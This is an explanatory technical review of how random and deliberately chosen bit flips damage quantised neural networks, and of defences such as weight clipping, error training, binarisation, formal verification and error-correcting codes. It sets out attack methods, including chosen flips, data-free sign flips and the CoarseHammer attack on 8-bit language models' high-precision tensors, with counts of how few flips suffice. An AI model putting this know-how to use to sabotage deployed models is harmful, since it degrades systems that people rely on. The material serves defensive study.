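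Even so, int8 weights tolerated many more flips than the 32-bit fixed-point weights in Ghavami and colleagues' tests of FitAct. With FitAct, VGG16 scored 90.28% on CIFAR-10 after about 1,400 flips. The best int8 scheme, with no activation bounds, scored 94.90% after about 22,000. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but flips in the 32-bit format could add thousands to a weight.

### Weight clipping

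Weight clipping limits every weight to a fixed range during training. After each update, the program replaces a weight w with

min(w_max, max(−w_max, w))

where w_max is the chosen limit. It treats the multipliers in normalisation layers slightly differently, because they normally start at 1 and a limit of 0.1 would cripple them. The program stores each multiplier as 1 + α and clips only α.

Stutz and colleagues combined clipping with their best 8-bit scheme.

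| w_max | Clean accuracy | 0.1% of bits flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 95.68% | 94.46% | 67.95% |
| 0.15 | 95.58% | 94.69% | 86.92% |
| 0.1 | 95.18% | 94.42% | 91.07% |
| 0.05 | 94.56% | 94.10% | 92.82% |
| 0.025 | 92.90% | 92.60% | 91.82% |

A limit of 0.15 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and recovered 19 points at the highest error rate in the table. The best limit depends on how many bits flip. At an error rate of 0.1%, limits below 0.15 do more harm than good, while at 1% a limit of 0.05 works best.

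Clipping reduces the largest weight and therefore the largest change a flip can cause, but this alone does not explain the benefit. If every weight in a layer becomes ten times smaller, so does the change from each flip, and the errors stay the same size relative to the weights. Stutz and colleagues tested this by shrinking the weights of an unclipped network to the range of one clipped at 0.25, using a version of the network whose predictions did not depend on the size of its weights. At a 1% error rate, the unclipped network scored 64.75% before shrinking and 64.72% after, while the clipped network scored 83.91%.

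The proposed explanation for the benefit is the interaction between weight clipping and the training loss. Minimising the loss encourages confident predictions, which need large differences between the class scores. A network normally produces these differences partly through a few large weights. With clipping, it has to combine many smaller ones.

Suppose a unit's inputs are all 1 and its weighted sum must be 10. The sum could come from ten weights of 1 or a hundred weights of 0.1. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by about 1 with ten weights and about 0.1 with a hundred. A hundred weights have more bits that can flip, but many small errors tend to average out better than a few large ones.

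Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network to be 90% confident in the correct class instead of 100%. This should reduce the pressure to use many weights. With a clipping limit of 0.15, label smoothing hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered accuracy at a 1% bit error rate from 86.92% to 70.60%. The result supports their explanation, although label smoothing could also make a network fragile by leaving smaller gaps between the class scores.

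A single limit for the whole network has the same weakness as a single scale, because it may restrict only the layers with the largest weights. In the follow-up, Stutz and colleagues gave each layer its own limit, proportional to the layer's largest weight in an unclipped network but never below a fifth of the overall limit. With an overall limit of 0.2, clean accuracy was 95.29% and accuracy at a 1% error rate was 93.47%, both higher than with a single limit of 0.05.

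### Training with flipped bits

Clipping makes a network more robust without showing it any errors. Stutz and colleagues went further by flipping random bits during training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights and quantise them.
2. Run a batch of images through the network and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the loss.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, run the same images again and repeat the calculation.
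4. Add the two sets of changes together and apply them to a full-precision copy of the weights that has no flips.

The network therefore minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L(clean weights) + L(weights with flipped bits)

Including the clean loss protects clean accuracy. The flips start only after the clean loss falls below 1.75, because the network may otherwise fail to learn. A CIFAR-10 network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, so the network needs to learn only a little before the flips start. Running every batch twice roughly doubles the computation in training but adds none at inference.

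The table gives Stutz and colleagues' results from the follow-up. The networks with error training saw a bit error rate of 1% in training.

| Weights | Clipping | Error training | Clean accuracy | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | None | No | 95.68% | 88.72% | 67.95% | 31.35% |
| 8-bit | One limit (0.1) | No | 95.18% | 93.05% | 91.07% | 87.78% |
| 8-bit | One limit (0.1) | Yes | 95.10% | 93.64% | 92.59% | 91.35% |
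| 8-bit | Per layer (0.25) | No | 95.04% | 93.79% | 92.96% | 91.86% |
| 8-bit | Per layer (0.25) | Yes | 95.38% | 94.38% | 93.64% | 92.98% |
| 4-bit | One limit (0.1) | No | 94.71% | 92.29% | 89.38% | 84.21% |
| 4-bit | One limit (0.1) | Yes | 94.61% | 92.96% | 91.66% | 90.23% |
| 4-bit | Per layer (0.25) | No | 95.37% | 93.85% | 92.66% | 91.30% |
| 4-bit | Per layer (0.25) | Yes | 95.17% | 94.05% | 93.35% | 92.52% |

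The best 8-bit network had 0.3 points lower clean accuracy than plain int8, but its relative accuracy drop at a 1% error rate was 1.8% instead of 29%. Most of this improvement came from clipping. Error training added less than a point at this rate when each layer had its own clipping limit, but it helped more at higher error rates or when all layers shared one limit.

Error training was less effective without clipping to limit the size of the weights. Some weights grew during training, which widened the quantisation range and so increased the effect of every flip.

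The flips also have to be different at every training step. An alternative is to measure which memory cells fail on a particular chip and train the network with exactly those flips. Stutz and colleagues simulated this with one fixed pattern at an error rate of 2.5%, and the network scored 92.13% with that pattern. When they kept only some of the same flips, reducing the rate to 1%, its accuracy fell to 85.86%, apparently because it had come to depend on the wrong values. A clipped version scored 92.59% with its own pattern but only 38.41% with new random patterns at the same rate.

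Training with random flips generalised much better to real hardware. Stutz and colleagues tested a network trained this way on error patterns measured from two chips. On one chip, the failures ran along columns of memory, and flips from 0 to 1 were about four times as common as flips from 1 to 0. The simulated errors had neither property, but the network still scored 92.66% at an error rate of about 1.1%.

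### Why 4-bit weights need clipping

The 4-bit results in the table are close to the 8-bit ones, but every 4-bit network used clipping. Stutz and colleagues found that their best quantisation scheme alone produced no robust networks at 4 bits or below, and that clipping was essential there.

The coarser steps at 4 bits probably matter more than the worst flip, which is only slightly larger than at 8 bits and so cannot be the main reason. In the earlier layer, a typical weight is 0.05 and the largest is 0.5, so the step between codes at 4 bits is 0.071. If the weights follow a bell curve, about half of them round to 0, and about 97% end up with a code of −1, 0 or 1, out of 15 available codes.

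Every flip in the 4-bit layer also moves a weight by at least 0.071, which is more than the size of a typical weight. At 8 bits, flipping any of the four lowest bits moves a weight by less than 0.05, so half of all flips do relatively little.

Clipping helps with both problems by removing the few large weights that stretch the range, which makes the steps smaller, and by pushing the network to use more of the remaining range. If the largest weight were 0.1, the 4-bit step would be 0.014, and a weight of 0.05 would have a code of 3 or 4 instead of 1. Stutz and colleagues found that clipping also improved clean accuracy at 4 bits and below, as expected if the unclipped networks left most of their codes unused.

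At 3 and 2 bits, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a further 1 to 2 points even with clipping. Adding bit flips reduced accuracy only slightly more than at higher precision, so most of the loss came from having so few quantisation levels.

### Harder tasks, batch normalisation and activations

These results depend on the task. Stutz and colleagues report that an int8 network with ordinary per-layer scales lost more than 7 points of accuracy on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, at a bit error rate of 0.001%, but less than half a point on CIFAR-10 at ten times that rate. Adding error training to clipping also helped less on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they trained a network with 2-bit weights that still classified 99.1% of digits correctly when one bit in eight had flipped, which makes the LeNet5 test look even less informative about harder tasks. Neither paper reports tests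 on the full ImageNet collection.

Robustness to bit flips also depends on the type of normalisation. Most of these networks use group normalisation, which calculates its mean and variance from the current input. Batch normalisation uses fixed values, which no longer fit once flips have changed the weights. Without clipping, replacing group normalisation with batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 95.68% to 96.17%, but lowered accuracy at a 0.5% error rate from 88.72% to 47.48%. When Stutz and colleagues recalculated the mean and variance from the test images, the damaged network's accuracy recovered to 90.37%. With both clipping and batch normalisation, accuracy was 91.75% without any recalculation, so clipping prevents most of the loss caused by batch normalisation at this error rate.

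They also quantised every parameter, including the biases and normalisation parameters that many int8 networks keep at higher precision. Their results are averages over random flip patterns, so they do not show how deliberately chosen flips would affect the networks.

Protecting the weights does not protect the activations, which a chip may store in the same unreliable memory. Stutz and colleagues quantised activations to 8 bits and flipped bits in them between layers. A network with per-layer clipping had 78.42% accuracy when 0.5% of its activation bits flipped, compared with 93.79% when the same share of its weight bits flipped. Training with flips in weights, inputs and activations together raised accuracy under activation flips to 86.49%, but lowered clean accuracy to about 91%.

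## 8-bit weights against deliberately chosen bit flips

Stutz and colleagues' best int8 networks stayed accurate after hundreds of thousands of random flips, but deliberately chosen flips do far more damage. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced an int8 ResNet-18 to chance accuracy on ImageNet by flipping 13 of its 93.5 million weight bits. Quantisation limited how much each flip could change a weight, but not the combined effect of several flips.

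### Thirteen flips in a ResNet-18

Rakin and colleagues took trained float32 networks, rounded the weights to 8 bits with one scale per layer, and simulated the flips. A program chose the flips one at a time, each to worsen the network's predictions further. An attack counted as successful once accuracy fell below 0.2%; random guessing would score 0.1%. The table gives the median of five trials, each with different sample images.

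| Network | Weight bits | Clean accuracy (int8) | Chosen flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.50% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.13% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.84% | 11 |

The 13 flips in ResNet-18 amount to about one bit in seven million. Flipping 100 random bits in the same network lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. (The paper's abstract gives a starting accuracy of 69.8%, but that figure is for the unquantised network.) The larger network was no safer, since ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits as ResNet-18 and the attack on it needed slightly fewer flips.

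Quantisation still made the attack harder. In the float32 version of ResNet-18, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin the network. The int8 version took about a dozen flips, and the attacker had to know which bits to flip. Finding those bits required the network's weights and a few hundred images, though even 16 images worked, but no training data or correct labels. Needing the weights is a real obstacle for an attacker who cannot see them, but many classifiers are free to download.

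### Why bounded changes add up

The training loss rises as predictions get worse. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and a flip changes that weight by δᵢ, then n flips change the loss by roughly

change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Int8 storage limits δ, the change a bit flip makes to a weight, to about the size of the largest weight in the tensor. It does not limit the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so an attacker can still choose flips that all raise the loss because the product of slope and δ is large and positive for each one. Random flips do less damage because most of the slopes are tiny and some of the products are negative, which lowers the loss.

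Suppose a unit in the layer from the earlier examples, whose largest weight is 0.5, has ten positive weights, each with an input of 1. Flipping the top bit of a positive weight lowers it by 0.504, so flipping the top bit of all ten lowers the unit's total by 5.04. Ten flips at random bit positions, in random directions, would typically shift the total by only about 0.65, and in a network with 11.7 million weights they would hardly ever land in the same unit.

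An activation bound would not help in this example, because the total falls below zero and ReLU outputs 0.

The formula is only a first approximation, because a top-bit flip is not a small change and later layers transform the error. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues found that twenty chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, close to chance, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through the following layers. In ResNets, however, the chosen flips were spread evenly across the layers, so early flips may not be more damaging in every network.

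They also trained a network with one chosen flip in every batch, but this did not make it more robust to the attack. Stutz and colleagues had made networks more robust to random flips by training with random flips, but their test errors resembled the training errors. A network with 93 million bits has too many possible combinations of chosen flips for training to cover.

### Damage that accuracy hardly shows

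An attacker may want a network to make one particular mistake rather than become useless. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) chose bit flips that made an int8 ResNet-18 label hens as geese. An average of 27 flips over three runs made it mislabel all 25 hen images in the test, while its overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.23% to about 59.5%. The number of flips varied a lot between runs.

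The side effects can be much smaller. In an int8 VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, some versions of the attack left accuracy on the other nine classes as high as 90.1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 91.6%. The flips in such an attack might not count as damaging under the usual 10% threshold.

Outside simulation, on a real computer, flipping two chosen bits in the stored weights of an int8 ResNet-20 made the network assign 89% of CIFAR-10 test images to a single class.

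Most of the flips in these attacks were in the last layer, which directly determines the class scores. Rakin and colleagues repeated the attacks without allowing any flips in that layer. All three kinds of attack still succeeded, with fewer than 30 additional flips, so a defence that works against one set of chosen flips may only force the attacker to choose others.

### Whether fewer bits help

One bit flip can change a 4-bit weight by only slightly more than an 8-bit weight, relative to the largest weight in its tensor. Consistent with this, Rakin and colleagues' 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 show no consistent effect of weight precision. The table gives the median number of chosen flips that pushed accuracy below 11%, calculated from the five trials they report for each network.

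| Network | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

Single trials ranged from 6 to 50 flips, so most of these differences could be chance.

In *T-BFA*, Rakin and colleagues attacked versions of ResNet-20 with weights quantised to as few as 2 bits. They used three attacks: making the network classify all images as one class, making it classify images from one class as another, and doing the latter while trying to keep images from the other classes correctly classified. The table gives the average number of flips.

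| Weight precision | Clean accuracy | All images to one class | One class to another | One class to another, others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 92.91% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 6 bits | 92.41% | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 bits | 91.33% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| 2 bits | 90.30% | 37.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 made no difference to the first attack. It did affect the third, which at 4 bits also reduced accuracy on the other classes to about 13%. At 2 bits, all three attacks needed at least four times as many flips as at 8 bits, but clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. The comparison covers one small network and one pair of classes, so it is weak evidence for the exact ratios.

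The change at 2 bits probably occurs because so few levels remain that a typical nonzero weight is as large as the largest one. In the earlier int8 layer, flipping the top bit changed a weight by ten times the size of a typical weight. At 2 bits there are no outliers, so a flip cannot be that large compared with the other terms in the sum.

### Binarised weights and activations

Binarisation is the extreme case of this. If every weight is −s or s, a flip changes one weight by 2s, only twice the magnitude of any other weight. In a unit with 576 inputs, the flip changes one of 576 terms whose weights all have the same magnitude.

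In 2020, He, Rakin and colleagues proposed binarising weights as a defence against chosen bit flips. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in that work, attackers needed 4 to 28 times as many flips after binarisation. *RA-BNN* also binarises the activations, then enlarges the network to recover the lost accuracy. These are its results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the attack aimed to reduce accuracy to chance.

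| ResNet-20 version | Clean accuracy | Chosen flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.70% | 28 |
| Binarised weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| Binarised weights and activations | 82.33% | 1,080 |
| Binarised and enlarged (RA-BNN) | 90.18% | 2,519 |

Small differences between such counts mean little, since the same paper gives 20 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-20 elsewhere and the median in the 2019 experiments was 10. Binarising the weights alone therefore gives a fairly modest gain. In the *T-BFA* tests, it raised the number of flips needed to make the network assign all images to one class from 5.2 to 35.5, which an attacker might still manage. Making the network larger without binarising it helped even less, and a ResNet-20 with 16 times the capacity needed 49 flips.

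The big jump in the number of flips needed came with binarised activations. An activation that can only be −1 or 1 has the tightest bound possible, so this network combines extreme versions of both defences. But some of the increase may come from the attack performing badly. The program chooses flips using the slope of the loss, and a function that switches between −1 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Software can substitute an approximate slope, but the program may then miss the most damaging bits, so a better search might need fewer than the 1,080 flips this one needed.

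### What RA-BNN recovers and what it costs

RA-BNN learns the width of each layer during training. Every possible channel has an on/off switch, which the network learns together with its weights. When a switch first turns on, the layer gains that channel. The growth stops early in training, and the enlarged network then trains again without the switches.

On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-18. They let the attacker make up to 5,000 flips.

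| ResNet-18 version | Weight bits | Clean accuracy | Flips | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 94 million | 69.1% | 13 | 0.11% |
| Binarised weights and activations | 12 million | 51.9% | 5,000 | 4.33% |
| RA-BNN | 73 million | 60.9% | 5,000 | 37.1% |

RA-BNN recovers about half the accuracy that full binarisation loses. It needs six times as many weights as the plain binarised network, although they take up less memory than the int8 network's. Its accuracy is still 8 points below int8, a relative drop of 12%, which is above the 10% threshold for a damaging flip.

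The paper describes RA-BNN as completely defending against 5,000 flips on ImageNet, but the network lost 39% of its accuracy. Enlarging the network does not always help either. To make the network classify every CIFAR-10 image as the same class, the attacker needed 529 flips on the plain binarised ResNet-20 but only 226 on the enlarged one.

Rakin and colleagues chose the limit of 5,000 flips because an earlier hardware attack had taken 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take about seven months. However, that attack had to get around strong memory protection. In the hardware tests for *T-BFA*, the final stage of an attack made up to 11 flips in less than 30 seconds. The number of flips an attacker can realistically make depends heavily on the machine.

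### Attacks without any images

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, showed that an attacker needs much less information. One version of their method only reads the stored weights, and the other also runs the network once on random noise. Both flip only sign bits. The table gives the number of flips that caused a relative accuracy drop above 99% on ImageNet.

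| Network | Reading the weights only | With one run on noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 | 2 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 5 | 4 |

Ten chosen sign flips caused a relative accuracy drop above 60% in 43 of the 48 ImageNet classifiers tested, whereas many could withstand up to 100,000 random ones. Network size was not clearly related to vulnerability.

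The damage can also appear suddenly. When the attacker only read the weights, EfficientNet-B4 lost 9.4% of its accuracy after nine flips and 97.8% after ten. A network that looks robust in a test with a few flips may therefore be close to failing. ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, lost only 28% after ten flips, but the test does not show the effect of an eleventh.

Networks that locate objects were just as fragile. One sign flip reduced a Mask R-CNN's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a network finds objects, from 0.38 to 0.01. In another case, a Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label.

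It is less clear how far these results apply to int8 weights. The paper labels the comparison in the first table above as int8, but its appendix gives nearly identical figures for full-precision networks. Flipping the sign bit negates a float32 weight. In int8, the same flip turns the code 127 into −1, which reduces the weight almost to zero, and changing 127 to −127 would take seven flips. The int8 attack should therefore do different damage, so identical counts would be surprising.

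Other figures also conflict. Two flips cause a 99.8% drop in Inception-V3 in one table and a 2.0% drop in another. The general finding is consistent with the earlier attacks, but the number of flips given for each network is unreliable.

### How existing defences fared

Galil and colleagues tested their method against a binarised ResNet-18 that they trained with the RA-BNN recipe. Three flips reduced its accuracy by 61% of the original value, and five reduced it by 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 results, in which binarised versions of ResNet-18 withstood more than a thousand flips.

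There are at least two possible explanations. The earlier attack may have been bad at finding the weak points of binarised networks, as the problem with slopes suggests. Alternatively, the network in the 2025 test may have kept some parameters in a wider format, such as those in an unconverted first layer or the normalisation weights, and the flips may have hit those. The second explanation seems more likely, because changing five of thousands of equally large weights should hardly matter. The evidence for binarisation will remain uncertain until someone runs both attacks on the same network.

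Another defence, weight scaling, multiplies the stored weights by a constant c and divides them by c before use. This shrinks an error of fixed size by a factor of c, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a sign flip, because −cw divided by c is still −w. Galil and colleagues report that scaling had no effect on their attack, though they give no figures.

### What formal verification can prove

These experiments can find a damaging flip, but they can't prove that none exists. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool that can prove this for small networks. It checks only whether flipping up to a given number of bits in one parameter can change the network's answer for a given image or any very similar image.

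The tool works in two steps:

1. It replaces the attacked parameter with the range of values that the flips could produce. For the 4-bit code −1, which is 1111 in binary, a single flip gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool calculates how far each unit's output could move as a result. If the correct class always keeps the highest score, the parameter is safe.
2. These ranges are wider than the real possibilities, so the first step can fail even if no flip is harmful. The tool then writes the question as an exact optimisation problem. A standard solver finds either a proof or a harmful flip, unless it runs out of time.

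With the flips treated as ranges, the first step took about 15 GPU-hours for the 8-bit networks, compared with 488 for checking each flip separately.

The main tests used fully connected MNIST classifiers. The table covers six small 8-bit networks, each checked on 20 images with one bit flipped anywhere in the network. "Safe" means no single flip can change the network's answer for that image.

| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Images proved safe | Images with a harmful flip |
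|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 20 |

In total, the tool proved 51 cases safe and found a harmful flip in 69. The paper reports that the tool verified the absence of attacks in all 2,160 tasks on small MNIST networks, which can only mean that, for every task, it either proved there was no harmful flip or found one.

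These results are consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that no single flip in an int8 LeNet5 caused a relative accuracy drop above 10%, because here a flip counts as harmful if it changes the answer for one image. Even the largest network in the table had a harmful flip for every image, although about 99.9% of its parameters were safe.

Results were worse for aircraft collision avoidance. Zhang and colleagues tested 8-bit versions of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn. They chose 55 pairs of a network and a safety property that the network satisfied without faults, and tested each pair with up to one, two and four bit flips in a single parameter. Of the 165 resulting tasks, the tool proved 14 safe, found a harmful fault in 133 and ran out of time on 18. Quantising a network to 8 bits therefore does not guarantee safety, even when only one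 parameter is corrupted.

The largest networks for which the tool could settle most tasks had about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters. It proved all 40 cases safe for individual images and one flip. When it also had to cover similar images and up to four flips in a parameter, with a limit of one hour per task, it settled 326 of 360 tasks for the smaller network and 306 of 360 for the larger one. The researchers also applied the first step to networks with up to 6 million parameters, but only to a random sample of parameters in each layer.

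ResNet-18 has about 90 times as many parameters as the larger of those two networks, and the attack on it changed several weights at once. Zhang and colleagues defend their focus on one parameter by arguing that flipping several chosen bits is slow and unlikely to succeed in practice. The *T-BFA* hardware tests, which used up to 11 flips, suggest otherwise. Covering two parameters would mean checking every pair, about 8.4 billion in a network with 130,000 parameters. For now, proofs can rule out a single fault in a small network, but not an attack like the one on ResNet-18.

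### Error-correcting codes and encoded weights

Verification can also identify the few parameters that might be vulnerable, so that engineers only have to protect those. One way to protect them is with an error-correcting code. A Hamming code, the classic example, can repair one flip among k data bits if it has r check bits, where

2ʳ ≥ k + r + 1

An error-correcting code that repairs one flip needs four check bits for a single 8-bit weight, which increases storage by 50%. For a block of eight weights it needs seven check bits, which adds only 11%, but it can then repair just one flip in the whole block. Another option is to store three copies of each weight's sign bit and take a majority vote, which adds 25% and leaves the other seven bits unprotected.

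These codes work well against rare random flips, which seldom hit the same block twice. An attacker who chooses the flips can aim for two in the same block, or two copies of the same sign bit. If each weight has a Hamming code, an attack that needs 13 flips in different weights without the code would need at least 26 to target the same weights. The extra flips must also hit exact positions, which may be harder on real hardware than making more flips.

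DeepNcode, a 2024 method by Velcický and colleagues, replaces each weight with a longer codeword. Valid codewords differ in several bits, and the decoder replaces a damaged codeword with the nearest valid one. For example, if any two valid codewords differ in at least five bits, the decoder can repair two flips. But enough flips can bring the stored bits closer to a different valid codeword, and the network then uses the wrong weight. Galil and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit this even without knowing the list of codewords. They do not report how many flips it takes, so it is unclear from their work how much harder DeepNcode makes an attack.

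Protecting only the most important weights adds much less overhead. Galil and colleagues chose which weights to protect using their own ranking, then ran the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack with up to ten flips. The table gives the average relative accuracy drop.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
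| MobileNetV2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |

Keeping three copies of the sign bit for 1% of an int8 network's weights would add only 0.25% to its storage. Storing the positions of those weights, at 24 bits each, would add about 3% in ResNet-18. Which weights are protected matters more than how many. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of sign bits hardly helped.

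The paper says that protecting 1% of the weights stops the attack in every network tested, but MobileNetV2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. The test also ended at ten flips, and a longer attack might get past this defence, as one got past the protected last layer in the *T-BFA* experiments.

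## The high-precision values that remain in a quantised network

The codes and copies described so far protect an 8-bit network's weights, but not its 32-bit biases or its scales. The biases and scales take up a small share of the network's memory, but a flip in one of them can do far more damage than a flip in a weight.

### Why an int8 network needs 32-bit numbers

In the int8 scheme that Jacob and colleagues designed, each unit multiplies 8-bit weight codes by 8-bit activation codes and adds up the products in a signed 32-bit integer (int32) called the accumulator. The weight codes run from −127 to 127 and the activation codes from 0 to 255, so a single product can reach 32,385. Two products that large would overflow a signed 16-bit integer, which holds at most 32,767, but an int32 accumulator can hold the sum of more than 66,000 of them.

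The bias goes into the same total. To add it with plain integer addition, the software has to store it in the same steps as the products:

bias scale = weight scale × activation scale

In the earlier example layer, the weight scale is 0.5/127. If ReLU6 keeps activations between 0 and 6, the activation scale is 6/255. The bias scale is then about 0.0000926. With steps this small, an 8-bit code could represent biases only up to about 0.012, so a bias of 0.1 would not fit.

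A separate, larger scale would make the bias fit into 8 bits but round it more coarsely. Jacob and colleagues explain that this is worse for a bias than for a weight, because the network adds the same bias to many outputs and a rounding error shifts them all in the same direction. Storing biases at 32 bits avoids the problem and takes little memory, because a network has far fewer biases than weights.

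### What one flip does to a bias

Take the unit from the earlier examples, with inputs 0.8 and 0.4, weights 0.15625 and 0.3, and a bias of 0.1. The input codes are 34 and 17, the weight codes are 40 and 76, and the bias code is 1,080. The total is

40 × 34 + 76 × 17 + 1,080 = 3,732

Multiplying by 0.0000926 gives 0.346, close to the exact total of 0.345. The software then converts the total to the 8-bit activation code 15, which represents 0.353.

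As with a weight code, flipping bit k of the bias changes the total by 2ᵏ steps, here of 0.0000926.

| Flipped bit of the bias | Change in the total | Activation (correct value 0.353) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00009 | 0.353 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.376 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.729 |
| 16 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 24 | 1,554 | 6 |
| 30 | 99,467 | 6 |
| 31 (sign) | −198,933 | 0 |

By comparison, flipping the sign bit of the first weight changes the total by 0.40 when that weight's input is 0.8, and has no effect when the input is 0. A corrupted bias shifts the total on every input, and in a convolutional layer it does so at every position in the image, because all the outputs in a channel share one bias.

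Half of the bits in this int32 bias are dangerous. A bias of 6 would need a code of about 65,000, which fits into the lower 16 bits, so flipping any of the upper 16 bits changes the total by more than 6, the whole range of ReLU6. In a float32 weight, usually only the top exponent bit can do this kind of damage.

### Random flips in the small tensors

Abumandour and colleagues compared the effects of bit flips in bias tensors and int8 tensors across six int8 convolutional networks, five for image classification and one for recognising spoken commands. They flipped one random bit in a tensor, recorded the squared change in the network's class scores, and averaged it over 200 trials. The change was 65 to 12,000 times larger for the median bias tensor than for the median int8 tensor, depending on the network. Because these changes are squared, the scores themselves typically moved about 8 to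 110 times as far.

ResNet18 scored 95.9% on CIFAR-10 without faults. One bit flip in a high-precision tensor lowered its accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of 0 for a flip in an int8 tensor. A flip in a high-precision tensor also changed a median of 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an int8 tensor.

Abumandour and colleagues used this finding to design an attack called CoarseHammer. It flips random bits within the high-precision tensors, so it is more targeted than flipping bits anywhere in the network but less targeted than choosing each bit. The attacker needs to know the network's structure but doesn't need its weights or any sample images.

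They tested it on the six convolutional networks and on 8-bit versions of four language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-4-Mini. A run succeeded if accuracy fell to chance. For the language models this meant 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

| | Six convolutional networks | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of flips | 32 | 64 |
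| Runs that reached chance, lowest rate for any network | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Median flips in successful runs, highest for any network | 14 | 24 |

In four of the convolutional networks, the median successful run needed two to four flips, compared with 6 to 19 for the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack. For these networks, choosing the right tensors to attack therefore mattered more than finding the most damaging bits among the weights.

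Random flips across the whole network did much less damage. Up to 64 flips hardly changed median accuracy in five of the six convolutional networks. Int8 tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks, so most random flips hit int8 values, where they do little harm. The exception was the speech network, which has the largest share of high-precision bits, 9.7%. About six of 64 random flips would hit those bits, and 33.4% of the network's runs fell to chance accuracy.

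The success rates assume that every intended flip happens. Abumandour and colleagues also ran the attack on a real desktop computer and report results for nine of the ten networks. In the median run, accuracy fell to 25% for all four language models and from 96.1% to 21.6% for ResNet50. The other four convolutional networks ended at or near chance.

CoarseHammer is a new preprint, and other researchers have had little time to check it. But its results for biases fit the calculation that about half of random flips in an int32 bias will be large enough to saturate a channel.

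In the language models, the main high-precision values are the weights of normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between the main layers. The official 8-bit files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store these weights in float32, a format in which usually only the top exponent bit is very dangerous to flip. With 64 random flips in float32 numbers, the chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit is about 87%, close to the lowest success rate of 81.5%. This would also explain why the language models withstood more flips than most of the convolutional networks.

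Flips spread over all the bits of the language models still reduced them to chance performance in up to 12.5% of runs. This is surprising because the 8-bit weight tensors hold over 99.96% of the bits, so 64 flips would miss the other tensors about 97% of the time. Flips in the quantisation scales may have caused these failures. A common 8-bit format for language models stores a 16-bit floating-point scale with every 32 weights, so scales make up about 6% of the bits. If these models use that format and the 99.96% figure includes the scales, 64 random flips would hit about four scale bits.

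### What this means for the random-flip results

Stutz and colleagues' best int8 networks kept more than 93% accuracy with 1% of their bits flipped, but these networks stored every parameter, including the biases, in 8 bits. A network with int32 biases in the same unreliable memory would probably fail at a much lower rate of bit flips.

ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has about 4,800 biases once software has merged batch normalisation into the convolutions, as it commonly does for int8 networks. At 32 bits each, they take up about 154,000 bits. A bit error rate of 0.002% would flip about three of those bits, roughly the number of flips that a successful CoarseHammer run needed on this network. Stutz and colleagues' networks tolerated a rate of 1%, which is 500 times higher. A designer who uses low-voltage memory to save energy therefore has to protect the biases or store them in fewer bits.

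### Narrower weights leave the biases unchanged

Cutting the weights to 6 or 4 bits did not stop CoarseHammer.

| Network | Weight format | Clean accuracy | Runs that reached chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 6 bits | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet8 | 4 bits | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet18 | 6 bits | 82.4% | 97.1% |
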